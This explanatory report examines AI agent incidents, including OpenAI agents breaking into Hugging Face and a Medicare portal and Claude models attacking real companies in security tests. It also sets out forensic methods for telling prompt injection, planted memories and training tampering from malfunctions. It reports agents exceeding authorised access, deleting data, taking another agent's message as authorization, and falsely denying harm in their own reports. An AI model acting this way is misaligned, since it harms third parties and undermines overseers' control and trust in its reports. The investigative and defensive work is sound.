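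The agents also influenced one another. One hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems, reasoning that its task did not extend to real outside infrastructure. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorization and continued. The message would have been a prompt injection if an outsider had posted it, but it came from another copy of the model that was trying to pass the same test. Other agents that read the same message board refused to take part, and one called the activity "clearly unethical".

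The evidence that OpenAI's agents were responsible is unusually strong because OpenAI and Hugging Face had investigated separately. OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the break-in. Hugging Face had also found the name of OpenAI's package server during its own investigation.

It is harder for an outsider to confirm that no person directed the agents, because the evidence comes from OpenAI's own logs. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another independent research organisation, spent six days in total at OpenAI examining the agents' behavior and reasoning. beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which reposts their summary, describes agents coordinating the hack on an unsanctioned message board.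 OpenAI had asked the reviewers to look only at July 7 to 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

### The Australian Medicare portal

The agents in the ExploitGym test were supposed to break into something, but in June 2026 another OpenAI agent entered a government system while working on a task unrelated to hacking. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that OpenAI's research team had asked the agent to research public spending on medicine. According to Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, the agent tried different techniques to get the information and gained unauthorized access to a portal for Medicare statistics.

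The portal also publishes statistics for anyone to download, so the agent had a legitimate reason to visit it. OpenAI says the agent saw aggregate health statistics and internal file names. Albanese says it also wrote files to an internal server. OpenAI didn't confirm this in its published account, and investigators were still examining it in late September, according to Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026). Both sides say there is no evidence that the agent reached personal records.

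OpenAI says it learned of the breach only in August, while reviewing what it calls "misaligned model activity". On September 10 it emailed a general government mailbox, and the message reached Australia's cyber security centre five days later. Albanese ordered a review of how the country responds to such incidents. He also sought advice on whether anybody had committed an offence and whether to involve the federal police.

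The public evidence that no attacker was involved is thinner here than for Hugging Face. It is mainly OpenAI's account of the assignment, which the prime minister repeated. If that account is right, this is the closest of the break-ins to an everyday failure, because an agent needed data for an ordinary research question and went beyond what the public was allowed to see.

### Anthropic's four incidents

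Anthropic searched its own records and found four cases in which Claude models had entered real organisations' systems during security tests. It disclosed three on July 30, 2026, and the fourth in September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. In each test, Anthropic had asked a model to break into a fictional target and retrieve a flag. The instructions didn't specify which systems the model was allowed to attack. They said it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

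| Model | What it did | How it understood the situation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 systems installed, then used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database | Repeatedly stated that it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it was not |
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | Attacked a real company with a name like its fictional target's, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records | Recognized that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise |
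| An internal research model | Broke into unrelated third-party accounts | Concluded that it was on a replica of the internet, and stopped when it realized that it wasn't |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into third parties' systems | Had tried to abort the task but couldn't |

The Opus 4.7 case resembles the shop's Thursday deletion, except that the model confused two companies instead of two tables. When Anthropic reran parts of the task with added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, the model went ahead with it much less often.

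The Mythos 5 case looks less like an honest mistake. Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures because the models' written reasoning kept referring to a simulation. It later decided it had relied too heavily on the models' stated beliefs. In reruns, stronger hints that the internet was real made Mythos 5 more likely to mention possible harm but barely changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now calls the conduct misaligned and attributes it to recklessness and a biased reading of the evidence.

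The internal research model's decision to stop may also have been lucky. When Anthropic reran that task, the model usually continued the attack.

Anthropic cites the test transcripts as evidence that no person directed the attacks. In them, the models worked for 10 to 34 hours with no human messages between their actions. A person did intend an attack in these tests, but only on a fictional target. Anthropic has notified the affected organisations, set stricter requirements for testing partners and given METR access for an independent investigation.

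Anthropic considers this behavior unlikely in ordinary use, when nobody has told the model to attack anything. That may be true of Claude, but OpenAI's Medicare case is a reason for caution about agents in general. Anthropic points out that better isolation would have prevented its four incidents, but that would not have been an option for an agent whose job was to research a question on the internet.

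Anthropic's four cases don't include an incident in the UK AI Security Institute's own testing, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions on the live internet. In that incident, the testers had deliberately given the model internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

### An intrusion that nobody intended

People who write about these break-ins still use the language of attacks, even when they know no person was attacking. OpenAI's technical report calls a dataset its own agent published "attacker-controlled". The Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) says that no human directed the attack, and also calls it the first publicly documented autonomous AI attack.

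The agents at Hugging Face easily fit MITRE's broad definition of an attacker, but not the ordinary one, which requires a person or group.

Under Bloomfield and Rushby's distinction, the incident was a security failure for Hugging Face, because the harm came from outside its system, and a safety failure for OpenAI, because its system did the harm. Both labels are correct, so an incident record that allows only one would mislead some readers.

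Hugging Face assumed that the intruder had a hostile operator. It had to remove the intruder and replace its own credentials either way, and an attack catalogue such as MITRE's ATT&CK could help it describe many of the intruder's steps. The assumption mattered more when Hugging Face tried to explain the incident. It guessed that the intruder was using a jailbroken commercial model or an unrestricted open-weight one. In fact, a developer had reduced its own model's safeguards for a test.

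SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* says there was "no external adversary" and calls the behavior "emergent excessive agency" rather than an attack. The behavior was emergent in that nobody specified it, but "excessive agency" fits less well, at least in OWASP's sense, which means a developer gave an agent power it didn't need. OpenAI did give its agents a shared password and a server with a route to the internet, but the agents got most of their access by breaking in. The term fits the PocketOS incident better, because Crane's token could already delete the database.

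### OWASP's exploit round-ups

OWASP also publishes quarterly round-ups that sort individual incidents under its lists, and it calls the incidents exploits in the titles. OWASP (2025) promised a "breakdown of the attack" for each incident, along with its impact and possible mitigations. That format suits an incident such as a stolen password, but the attack section would be empty for Yue's inbox because there was no attacker.

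The first round-up of the year from OWASP (2026) covers January 1 to April 11, a period that included Yue's lost email and the leak at Meta. Claw Times says the report documents eight incidents and maps each to both of OWASP's top-ten lists, and it describes the incidents as a range of "attack patterns". SC Media's *AI-driven attacks target governments, cloud agents, supply chains* also summarizes the report as evidence of what attackers now do with AI. Its leading example is a breach of Mexican government agencies in which attackers used Claude and ChatGPT.

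The second round-up covers six selected cases from April to June. OWASP says they show how AI tools can turn "ordinary inputs or delegated access" into security exposure. This wording doesn't require an attacker and would fit the PocketOS deletion well. The third round-up covers July to September, when the Hugging Face, Medicare and Anthropic incidents all became public. OWASP describes its contents as "security incidents and exploit disclosures", which is broader than the title, and includes the numbers of published vulnerabilities where they exist.

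These summaries don't name the cases in the second and third round-ups, or give a rule for whether an event without an attacker counts as an exploit. The method could include such an event, since an editor could file the PocketOS deletion under excessive agency on one list and privilege abuse on the other without claiming that anyone had attacked the company. But a reader who saw only those two labels under the heading "exploit" would probably assume there had been an attack.

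### Limits of the case reports

The incidents that became public are not a fair sample. Lemkin, Yue and Crane each told their own story to an audience that a small company would lack. The break-ins became public because a victim noticed or a developer searched its records. OpenAI didn't know about the Medicare breach for about two months. Ax Sharma of Manifold Security told Coker that other organizations should assume they can't see such behavior either, unless they monitor their agents.

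Many of the accounts also come from one side. Crane was a founder with customers to answer to, which gave him a reason to emphasize his suppliers' failings. AI companies may want to play down their mistakes, but SANS Internet Storm Center warned that OpenAI's first disclosure also advertised how capable its models were, and advised treating it as marketing until somebody corroborated it. The matching credentials and the outside review have since provided much of that corroboration. In the Medicare portal case, the two sides still disagreed in September about whether the agent had written any files.

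These cases can't provide a failure rate because no one knows how many agents did similar work without causing harm. Anthropic comes closest to providing that count. Its first search covered about 141,000 transcripts of security tests in which it thought a model might have reached the internet, and it found three incidents involving six runs, or about one run in 23,500. But the search missed a set of transcripts from runs that had internet access, including the one with the fourth incident. It also isn't clear how many of the 141,000 runs had a working connection. If most did not, the rate among those that did was much higher.

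Anthropic later widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases of similar or worse severity. Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is not a very meaningful rate, because most of the transcripts probably came from tasks that offered no opportunity for a break-in. The search also did not measure how often agents delete their own operators' files.

Rates from security tests don't transfer easily to products. OpenAI found that the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with ChatGPT's production software and instructions. Anthropic rebuilt the Mythos 5 scenario as a simulation. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so Anthropic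 is cautious about whether they would behave the same way on the real internet.

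## How can an investigator tell an attack from a malfunction?

Hugging Face mistook OpenAI's agents for an attacker's, and Alibaba's engineers at first suspected an intruder when their own model started mining cryptocurrency. Both mistakes were reasonable, because an attack and a malfunction can cause the same damage and leave the same commands in the logs.

An investigator should first check that the agent did the damage. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) compared 253 records of agent incidents with the most detailed sources they could find. They corrected 76 records and found that two more conflicted with the sources. In one of those two, according to a headline, an AI agent had deleted the finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and blamed human error. A database's login records can quickly show whether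 the agent did the damage if it has its own account, but not if it shares one with an employee.

If the agent did do it, three questions remain:

- Did the agent read hostile text, or text that looks like an instruction?
- Did that text cause the action?
- Did somebody plant the text on purpose?

An incident is a prompt injection attack only if the agent read text that someone wrote to manipulate it, and that text caused the harmful action. It is not prompt injection if the agent reads a hostile email but deletes a table for an unrelated reason, or if it obeys a sentence that somebody wrote for a human colleague. If the agent read nothing suspicious, a malfunction becomes more likely, though an attacker could still have tampered with the model or one of its tools.

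Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, recommend treating "benign but harmful" behavior as the null hypothesis, the explanation an investigator keeps until there is evidence against it. Nearly all the other causes they list are attacks, such as poisoned training data, so an investigator who left out the null hypothesis would almost always conclude that an attack had occurred.

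### Which records help

| Question | Useful records | What is often missing |
|---|---|---|
| Did the agent read suspicious text? | Everything the model received, including documents, memory entries and tool results | The exact text the model had at the moment it acted |
| Did the text cause the action? | Tool calls with their times and results; the model version, settings and permissions in force; replays | The old model version, or the earlier contents of memory and databases |
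| Did somebody plant it on purpose? | Sender details, edit histories, login and network records | Records that belong to other companies |

*Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (Gruber and Hilgert, 2026) examines what OpenClaw leaves on a computer's disk. The richest source is its session transcripts, which contain users' messages, whatever reasoning the model's provider released, and each tool call with its result. OpenClaw also keeps separate runtime logs. If a tool call appears in those logs but not in the transcript, somebody may have edited the transcript.

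OpenClaw doesn't store the full text it assembles for the model at each step, so an investigator has to reconstruct it. The agent's memory files may have changed since the incident, and the transcript won't show changes a person made by hand. An agent's instruction can also look like it came from a human, because when an OpenClaw agent delegates work to a subagent, the subagent's transcript records the instruction as a "user" message.

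In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) describe three kinds of cause and the records that help to identify each. System factors, such as training data and scaffolding, stay the same from one use to the next, and change logs help to reveal them. Contextual factors include the task, the tools and the text the agent reads, so investigators need the agent's prompts and the web content it read. Cognitive errors are failures to notice, understand, decide or act correctly. The term doesn't imply that a model thinks like a person, and the evidence for these errors comes mainly from the model's outputs and reasoning. Ezell and colleagues want every incident report to name the exact model and system version, because nobody can reconstruct the incident without that information.

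Few investigators have all of these records. The shop can read its agent's logs, prompts and memory, but only the developer has the model's weights and training data. A regulator may start with only the reported outputs. Dehghantanha and Homayoun point out that the evidence closest to the decision disappears fastest, while the most durable evidence, about training, usually stays with the developer. The EU AI Act will require automatic event logs for high-risk AI systems, which should help companies that deploy other people's models but won't give them access to the training data.

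### A replay experiment

The following case is invented. The shop's live customer table is empty again. The logs show that the agent deleted the rows shortly after reading a supplier's data import guide, which includes the sentence "Clear existing customer records before importing."

The investigator restores the shop's data in an isolated copy, where the agent can't reach any real system. She runs the agent 20 times from the point where it opened the guide, then 20 more times with neutral text of the same length in place of the guide. Wang and colleagues use a similar control when they replay injections, because deleting the text would also shorten the record, which alone might change what the agent does.

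The agent deletes the live table in 14 of the 20 runs with the guide and in 2 of the 20 without it. Could this be luck? If the guide made no difference, the 16 deletions would be scattered at random over the 40 runs. The probability that 14 or more of them would fall in the guide's half is

[C(20,14) × C(20,2) + C(20,15) × C(20,1) + C(20,16) × C(20,0)] / C(40,16) ≈ 0.00012,

where C(*n*,*k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from *n*. That is about one chance in 8,000, so luck is a poor explanation. This calculation is Fisher's exact test, which Wang and colleagues also use.

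The size of the effect is less certain than its existence. The 95% confidence intervals (Wilson's method) for the deletion rate are 48% to 85% with the guide and 3% to 30% without it. Smaller experiments can easily mislead. If the true rates were 70% and 10%, an investigator who ran each version once would see a deletion with the guide and none without it only 63% of the time.

The replays support the claim that the guide contributed to the deletion, but they don't show that anybody planted the sentence. The supplier may have written it for people setting up a new system, or an attacker may have added it last week. The model receives the same words either way, so no number of replays can distinguish the two explanations.

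The agent also deleted the table twice without the guide, so if the shop only blocks the supplier's documents, it can expect to lose the table again. Assuming that the guide never prevents a deletion, about 2 of the 14 deletions would have happened anyway. The chance that the guide made the difference in the original incident is therefore about 12 in 14, or 86%. Even if all 20 runs without the guide had been clean, the result would still have been compatible with a true failure rate of up to 16%.

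### When a replay misleads

An investigator may no longer have the model that did the damage, because developers update and retire models, sometimes without telling customers. Dehghantanha and Homayoun want a verifiable record that ties each observed behavior to a specific model version and configuration. Wang and colleagues found that the model version can affect whether a harm recurs. They built 108 offline replications of publicly reported incidents and ran them on five current models. None of the five repeated the harm in 51 of the replications, but older or weaker models repeated it in 23 of those 51 with everything else unchanged. One of the 23 replicated an agent's mistaken transfer of $441,000 from a cryptocurrency wallet.

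Another of the 51 was EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let a malicious email extract private data. Microsoft fixed it in 2025 after researchers reported it, so the flaw was real, but none of the models that Wang and colleagues tried reproduced it.

Whether an attack reproduces can also depend on small details of the product around the agent. In 11 of the 51 replications, the public report had left out a detail needed to reproduce the attack. For example, some attacks work only if the product automatically loads an image from the agent's reply, which sends data to the attacker without a click. When the team restored the missing details, 8 of the 11 attacks reproduced.

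An agent's memory can also change how it behaves. Gruber and Hilgert found that the same request for a reminder could make OpenClaw either create a scheduled job or edit a notes file, depending on what else was in the model's context. An agent that has kept working for a month after the incident has different memories and may behave differently.

Even a careful snapshot can be incomplete. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved 24 states of a simulated environment in which tools sometimes failed at random. They used a fixed program instead of a language model to rule out variation from the model. Copies restored from the same snapshot always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The snapshots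 had omitted the position of the random-number generator, and once the team saved that too, every copy matched the original. The differences never changed the final result in this test, so their practical importance is uncertain. Still, replays can agree with one another and be wrong, so an investigator should first replay the unedited record and compare it with what happened.

An exact match is often impossible with a real model, because hosted models can give different answers to the same input even at a temperature of zero, the setting meant to remove randomness (Shah, 2026, *Causal Agent Replay*). Investigators therefore have to compare rates over many runs, as in the shop's case, and a rare slip may not recur in any of them. Wang and colleagues reran the harmful step in 208 sessions and classified 14 as rare slips, because the same model seldom chose that step again.

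### Finding the step that went wrong

A long task may contain hundreds of steps, and the agent often decides on a harmful action before the step that carries it out. Shah gives the example of a support agent that reads an injected instruction, decides to give a refund, and then calls the refund tool. To find the decision, Shah's software goes back to each step, lets the model choose again, and runs the task forward many times. The point of commitment is the last step at which choosing again still changes the outcome. In the shop's case, this might be the step at which the agent wrote a plan for the import, several steps before it sent the delete command.

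Researchers have tried to save this effort by having a language model read the transcript. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, built a benchmark for this task called Who&When. They define the decisive error as the earliest one whose correction, with later steps adjusted accordingly, would have turned failure into success. Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling 184 failures from 127 systems of cooperating agents, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels. At best, language models correctly named the responsible agent 53.5% of the time and the decisive step only 14.2%.

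Newer models do better on the same benchmark. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Terra found the right step in 52.4% of short transcripts. On long transcripts, which average 29 steps, Claude Opus 4.8 had the best score for finding the step, at 39.3%. Claude Opus 5 identified the right agent in 82.1% of the long transcripts. The scores for long transcripts appear to rest on only 28 cases, so small differences between models mean little. A model that identifies the right agent but the wrong step can still save an investigator time, but its answer isn't enough to close a case.

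The labels in such benchmarks also come from reading transcripts. Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that a person or model who only reads a transcript can't tell a cause from something that happened to occur nearby. In the shop's case, for example, the transcripts of all 14 deletions with the guide show the agent reading the guide and then emptying the table, though about two of those deletions would have happened without it.

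A successor, Who&When Pro, starts from known causes instead. Its creators inserted one error into each of a set of successful runs and kept the 12,326 that failed as a result, according to *ReCast* (2026). This makes the labels more reliable but can leave artificial clues. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found that models trained on benchmark labels had learned to detect where one agent's reasoning stopped. They beat GPT-4.1 by 41 percentage points, but adding more reasoning after the stopping place lowered their scores by up to 99 points.

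None of this research establishes whether there was an attacker. The failures in Who&When are mostly wrong answers to research questions. A method with a perfect score would locate the error without showing whether an attacker had caused it.

Wang and colleagues come closer to what an investigator needs because they test the cause that a report names. For the Replit incident, they built a project whose tests shared a database with the live site, and a control version whose tests used a temporary database. The five models deleted the live rows in about half of the sessions with the shared database and in none of the 15 control sessions. Across all the replications, each model caused the reported harm in 18% to 33% of sessions with the suspected cause and in at most 1% of sessions without it. The Replit results show that a shared database can lead to the reported loss, but they don't prove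 that it did in July 2025, because the team didn't have Replit's logs and used newer models.

### The agent's own account

Agents' reports of their own work are often wrong, so an investigator who asks the agent what happened may get a false answer. In the harmful sessions that Wang and colleagues studied, Gemini 3.5 Flash omitted or denied the harm in its final message in 77 of 136 cases, and GPT-5.6-luna did so in 18 of 49. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 20,574 coding sessions in which inaccurate self-reports made up 22.58% of episodes of misaligned behavior. In October 2026, OpenAI described a case in which an agent falsely denied what it had done.

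*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) collects cases in which an agent admitted that a claim was false or unsupported after a user challenged it. But an admission is weak evidence too. If an investigator asks "Did the supplier's guide tell you to do this?", the question becomes part of the model's input, and the model may simply agree.

Reasoning that the model wrote before it acted is more useful because later questions can't have influenced it, but it is still incomplete. Gruber and Hilgert found that some providers release only summaries of a model's reasoning, and they cite research showing that models often fail to mention the cues that shaped their answers. Wang and colleagues examined 164 harmful sessions from two models. The agent's text never named the danger before the harmful step, although in 64 of the sessions the agent had already read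 a tool result that revealed it. So the guide could have caused the deletion even if the shop's agent never mentioned the guide in its reasoning.

An agent's account can suggest what to test. If the agent blames the guide, the investigator can replay the task without it.

### Harmless text and planted memories

An investigator who finds the text that led an agent to do harm hasn't necessarily found an attacker, because an agent can obey text that nobody meant as an instruction to it. Wang and colleagues tested for this by removing text from harmful sessions and having the model choose again at the harmful step. Removing an attacker's text at least halved the rate of harm in 13 sessions, and removing a third party's text did so in 21 sessions with no attacker. These counts depend on which incidents the team chose to rebuild, so they don't show which cause is more common in practice.

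*TracLLM* (2025) describes software that traces a model's output to the passages responsible for it. The paper's examples include a joke comment and malicious text. The software can identify the passage but not why someone wrote it.

Investigators have to look elsewhere for evidence of purpose. The shop could ask the supplier whether it wrote the sentence about clearing records, and check whether an unfamiliar account had edited the file. Text that is invisible to human readers, or that gives an outside address for stolen data, would point strongly to an attack. A plain sentence in a plausible place could be innocent or the work of a careful attacker.

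An attacker can plant a false memory in an AI assistant weeks before it causes damage. In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) put instructions in documents that made assistants store false memories about their users. For example, an assistant might store that the user always wants exported files uploaded to a certain outside address. The memory can take effect in a later conversation, where the original document no longer appears. GPT-5.5 stored the false memories in up to 99.8% of tests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was far more resistant and stored only 15 in 200 tests aimed at agents' actions.

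An investigator who looks only at the day of the damage will find a memory entry that could just as easily have come from something the user said. She needs to know when the agent wrote the entry and what it was reading at the time. The source is harder to trace if the agent has copied the content. *MemoryDojo* (2026) distinguishes persistence, in which the original entry survives, from propagation, in which the agent writes the false content into new entries or adds it to harmless ones. After propagation, the entry that caused the damage may date from a session in which the agent read nothing hostile, and deleting the original entry leaves the copies in place.

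### Tampering in training

The two deletions without the guide don't prove an innocent flaw, because somebody could have tampered with the model before the shop used it. The agent would then misbehave in every replay, whichever document the investigator removed.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun illustrate the problem with a hypothetical financial assistant that steers clients towards a fraudulent product. The firm using the assistant has a suspicious entry in its document store, but the entry alone doesn't reproduce the behavior in replays. The model's developer traces the behavior to poisoned examples in the training data. A regulator with access only to outputs can confirm that the assistant behaves badly but can't tell why, and by then the developer has updated the model.

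In this story, only the developer can reach a confident answer. But Dehghantanha and Homayoun warn that methods for tracing behavior to training data give indications, not automatic proof. A bad training example may be an honest mistake, so the developer has to find out who added it and why.

### Attacks that need a mistake to succeed

Many incidents have more than one cause. Of the 118 harmful sessions in which Wang and colleagues could identify any cause, 62 had several.

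In the EchoLeak case, for example, Ezell and colleagues identify three likely contributors: the email with hidden instructions, the software around the model that failed to filter it, and the model that followed the instructions. Public information wasn't enough to tell whether the model had classified the instructions as a legitimate request, or had classified them as suspicious and followed them anyway.

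The shop could test a second possible cause by repeating its invented experiment with an account that can't delete live records:

| | Account that can delete live records | Account that can't |
|---|---|---|
| With the guide | 14 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| With neutral text | 2 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

If an attacker did plant the sentence, the guide was an attack, but it succeeded only because the agent had a permission it didn't need. Adding up the separate effects of the guide and the permission overstates their combined effect. Removing only the guide lowers the deletion rate from 70% to 10%, and removing only the permission lowers it from 70% to zero. Those reductions add up to 130 percentage points, but the rate can't fall by more than 70.

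Shah's software handles such overlaps between steps with Shapley values, which average each cause's effect over every order in which the causes could be added. Here, the permission adds 10 points if it comes first and 70 if it comes second, for an average of 40. The guide adds nothing if it comes first and 60 points if it comes second, for an average of 30. Shah checked the method on a simulated failure that required two steps to go wrong together. It assigned the steps 0.44 and 0.45, close to an equal split of the true total of 0.91.

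The permission gets the larger share because it also allows the deletions that happen without an attacker. This is a good reason to fix it first, but it doesn't make the attacker less responsible. An incident record should list both causes, because listing only the injection would leave out the flaw that the shop can repair.

### An intrusion seen from the victim's side

A company that finds someone else's agent in its systems can see what the agent did, but not what it had read or what its owner had asked for. The company therefore can't answer any of the three questions without help.

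*Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) proposes a way to trace an agent to its owner. An authority puts a distinctive piece of text, called a canary, where the agent will read it. If the owner isn't trying to hide, the canary reaches the company that runs the model along with everything else the agent reads, and that company can then help identify the owner. An owner who expects this could filter the canary out.

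Finding the agent's owner doesn't settle whether there was an attack. The owner may have ordered the intrusion, the agent may have gone beyond an innocent task, or a third party may have hijacked the agent, which would make the owner a victim too. The company needs the owner's task instructions and logs to tell these apart, but an owner who ordered the intrusion has a reason to call it an accident. Independent review of the logs, such as OpenAI allowed after the Hugging Face break-in, makes a claim of accident easier to believe.

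### Acting before the cause is known

If the shop treats an attack as a malfunction, the attacker may keep their access, and other agents may read the same planted text. If the shop treats a malfunction as an attack, it may accuse an innocent supplier and spend weeks looking for an attacker while the agent keeps its dangerous permission.

Past incidents give a rough estimate of how likely an attack is. Of the 72 incidents in Wang and colleagues' collection that caused real-world harm, 62 had no attacker. If the same share applied to the shop, the chance of an attack would be 10 in 72, or about 14%. A precaution that helps only against attackers would then be worth taking if the loss it prevented in an attack were more than about seven times its cost. Replacing a few passwords easily meets that test, but hiring an outside firm to hunt for an intruder may not.

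The 14% is only a guide, because it comes from public incidents and the labels are uncertain. A second model relabelled the 72 incidents without seeing the first labels, and in 66 cases its labels matched them on whether there was an attacker. Specific evidence should quickly outweigh the average. For example, hidden text in the supplier's guide would make an attack far more likely than 14%.

Whatever the cause, responders should first suspend the agent, revoke its credentials, restore the data to a separate copy and remove the permission to delete live records. They should also search for other agents that read the guide, since a dangerous sentence could mislead those agents too, even if its writer meant no harm.

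Investigators should save evidence before cleaning up, starting with whatever will disappear first. When it starts up, OpenClaw deletes runtime logs more than 24 hours old, so restarting the agent the next day could destroy logs that investigators need. They should then copy the agent's memory, documents and settings, and record the exact model version.

The model's provider may hold further logs, but not for long. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and that some customers of Anthropic and OpenAI had agreements under which the companies stored nothing. On the first day, the shop should ask its provider to keep the relevant logs, even if the shop still believes the deletion was an accident.

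The first entry in the incident record can leave the cause open. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) labels 487 agent-related events by causal role, mechanism and outcome, and marks missing information. The shop could likewise write that the agent read a sentence that looked like an instruction, that the sentence probably contributed to the deletion, and that nobody yet knows whether someone planted it. If the supplier later confirms that the sentence has been in its guide for years, the shop can update only the last point.

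## Can a failure without an attacker get a vulnerability number or a severity score?

The shop's incident record describes one event at one company. Security teams have a standard way to warn any other companies that use the same agent. They give the flaw a CVE number, classify it with an entry from MITRE's list of weaknesses (CWE), and rate its severity with a CVSS score. A failure without an attacker can sometimes lead to a CVE number, but scoring it is harder because the scorer has to describe an attack.

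### What counts as a vulnerability

Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) is an international programme that gives publicly disclosed flaws identifiers so that people know they are discussing the same flaw. Organisations called CVE numbering authorities assign the identifiers. Many are software suppliers that cover their own products, and others include researchers, national response teams and bug bounty providers.

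The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since August 25, define a vulnerability in two parts. The first covers "weaknesses in a Product that can be exploited", with harm to confidentiality, integrity or availability. The second covers conditions or behaviors that allow the violation of "an explicit or implicit security policy".

"Can be exploited" requires only that an attack be possible. Nobody attacked the shop's agent on Thursday, but Monday's email had already shown that an attacker could use the same permission. If a supplier sold the agent with that permission switched on, a numbering authority that learned of the flaw from Thursday's accident could still give a number to the flaw, though not to the deletion.

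A failure that no attacker can bring about is harder to classify. Suppose a coding agent occasionally deletes live data because it mistakes a live database for a test one, and nothing an outsider does makes this more likely. The first part of the definition excludes this flaw because no one can exploit it. The second part would include it if the semicolon means "or", because the agent violates an implicit policy against deleting live data. If the second part only restates the first, the flaw is still excluded.

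The rules don't settle this, though only one of their three examples of a security impact mentions an attacker. The Erlang Ecosystem Foundation, which assigns vulnerability numbers for software related to the Erlang programming language, quotes a narrower definition that it attributes to the CVE glossary. That definition requires a weakness to cause harm "when exploited", so the confused coding agent would probably not qualify.

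The CVE Program tells a numbering authority that can't reach a clear decision to err on the side of assigning a number, so that people can discuss the "Vulnerability-like" issue. Some borderline agent failures should therefore get numbers, even though the program's definition of a vulnerability includes the word "exploited".

### Settings, suppliers and shared models

Other rules could exclude more accidents than the definition does. Authorities shouldn't assign numbers to flaws in products that were never publicly available. This excludes the shop's agent if the shop built it for itself, and Alibaba's ROME during its training. Authorities also shouldn't count a well-documented change that an authorized user makes to a product's settings as a vulnerability. If the shop bought a read-only agent and then gave it permission to delete, that would be the shop's mistake and not a vulnerability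 in the agent.

However, the August 2026 revision added guidance that authorities should treat a default setting as a vulnerability if it produces surprising or poorly documented security behavior. This could matter in a case like PocketOS's, where the founder didn't know that a token for managing web domains could also delete storage. If a cloud host gives tokens that power by default and doesn't document it, the default could get a vulnerability number even if only an agent working for an honest user had misused it.

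The 2024 rules made assignment technology-neutral, so an authority can't refuse a number solely because the product is an AI system. Notes from a CVE Program (2024) workshop summarize the change as "Open season on cloud! And AI! Anything!" The revision histories for 2025 and 2026 list no changes specific to AI. The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* concerns AI companies because their models may find vulnerabilities faster than the existing process can handle, not because the models might misbehave.

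The supplier usually decides first whether its own product has a vulnerability, and it may prefer to classify a deletion as user error. If the flaw is already public and the supplier refuses to assign a number or doesn't answer within 72 hours, a supervising body in the programme decides. A report may not be considered for a number at all if the supplier's staff only handle attacks. Microsoft's 2019 guide for its security responders, for example, covered only malicious behavior.

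Many products can share one error-prone model. Under the CVE rules, each product that uses a shared component insecurely gets its own number, unless there is no secure way to use the component, in which case one number covers them all. Developers can limit the damage from a model's mistakes by restricting its permissions, so each agent whose developers didn't do this would seem to get its own number. This fits OWASP's view that excessive agency is a fault in the software around the model, but it leaves the model's tendency to misread requests without a number.

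A CVE record should also name the versions in which the supplier fixed the flaw. That works for a missing permission check but less well for a retrained model, because retraining might only reduce a mistake from one run in 100 to one in 1,000. When a fix is incomplete, the rules let an authority treat what remains as a new vulnerability or keep the old CVE number, but a customer would need to know how often the mistake still happens.

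Classifying the weakness is easier. Each record must give a type or cause, preferably from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), which has entries for running with unnecessary privileges (CWE-250) and failing to validate a generative model's output (CWE-1426). Either could apply to an agent that deletes live data by mistake.

### Scoring a deleted database

Suppose an honest user asks a coding agent to fix a bug, and the agent deletes the production database without anyone asking it to. A security team wants to know how severe the flaw is.

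The *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (CVSS), from FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, rates vulnerabilities from 0 to 10. The current version, 4.0, came out in November 2023, according to the US government's vulnerability catalog, the NVD. The base score reflects traits of a flaw that don't change over time and assumes the reasonable worst-case impact. Five of its metrics describe how an attacker exploits the flaw, and the rest describe the damage. In the table, the database counts as part of the vulnerable system.

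| Base metric | What the scorer must decide | The deleted database |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | How close the attacker must be, physically or over a network | Nobody attacked, and the agent was already connected |
| Attack complexity | Whether the attacker must get around defences | Unclear, because the agent used access it already had |
| Attack requirements | Whether the attack depends on particular conditions | Unclear, though the agent needed a task to work on |
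| Privileges required | What access the attacker needs beforehand | The agent had permission to delete, but it isn't clear whose privileges count |
| User interaction | Whether someone other than the attacker must take part | The user assigned the task, but not as part of an attack |
| Confidentiality | How much secret information leaked | None |
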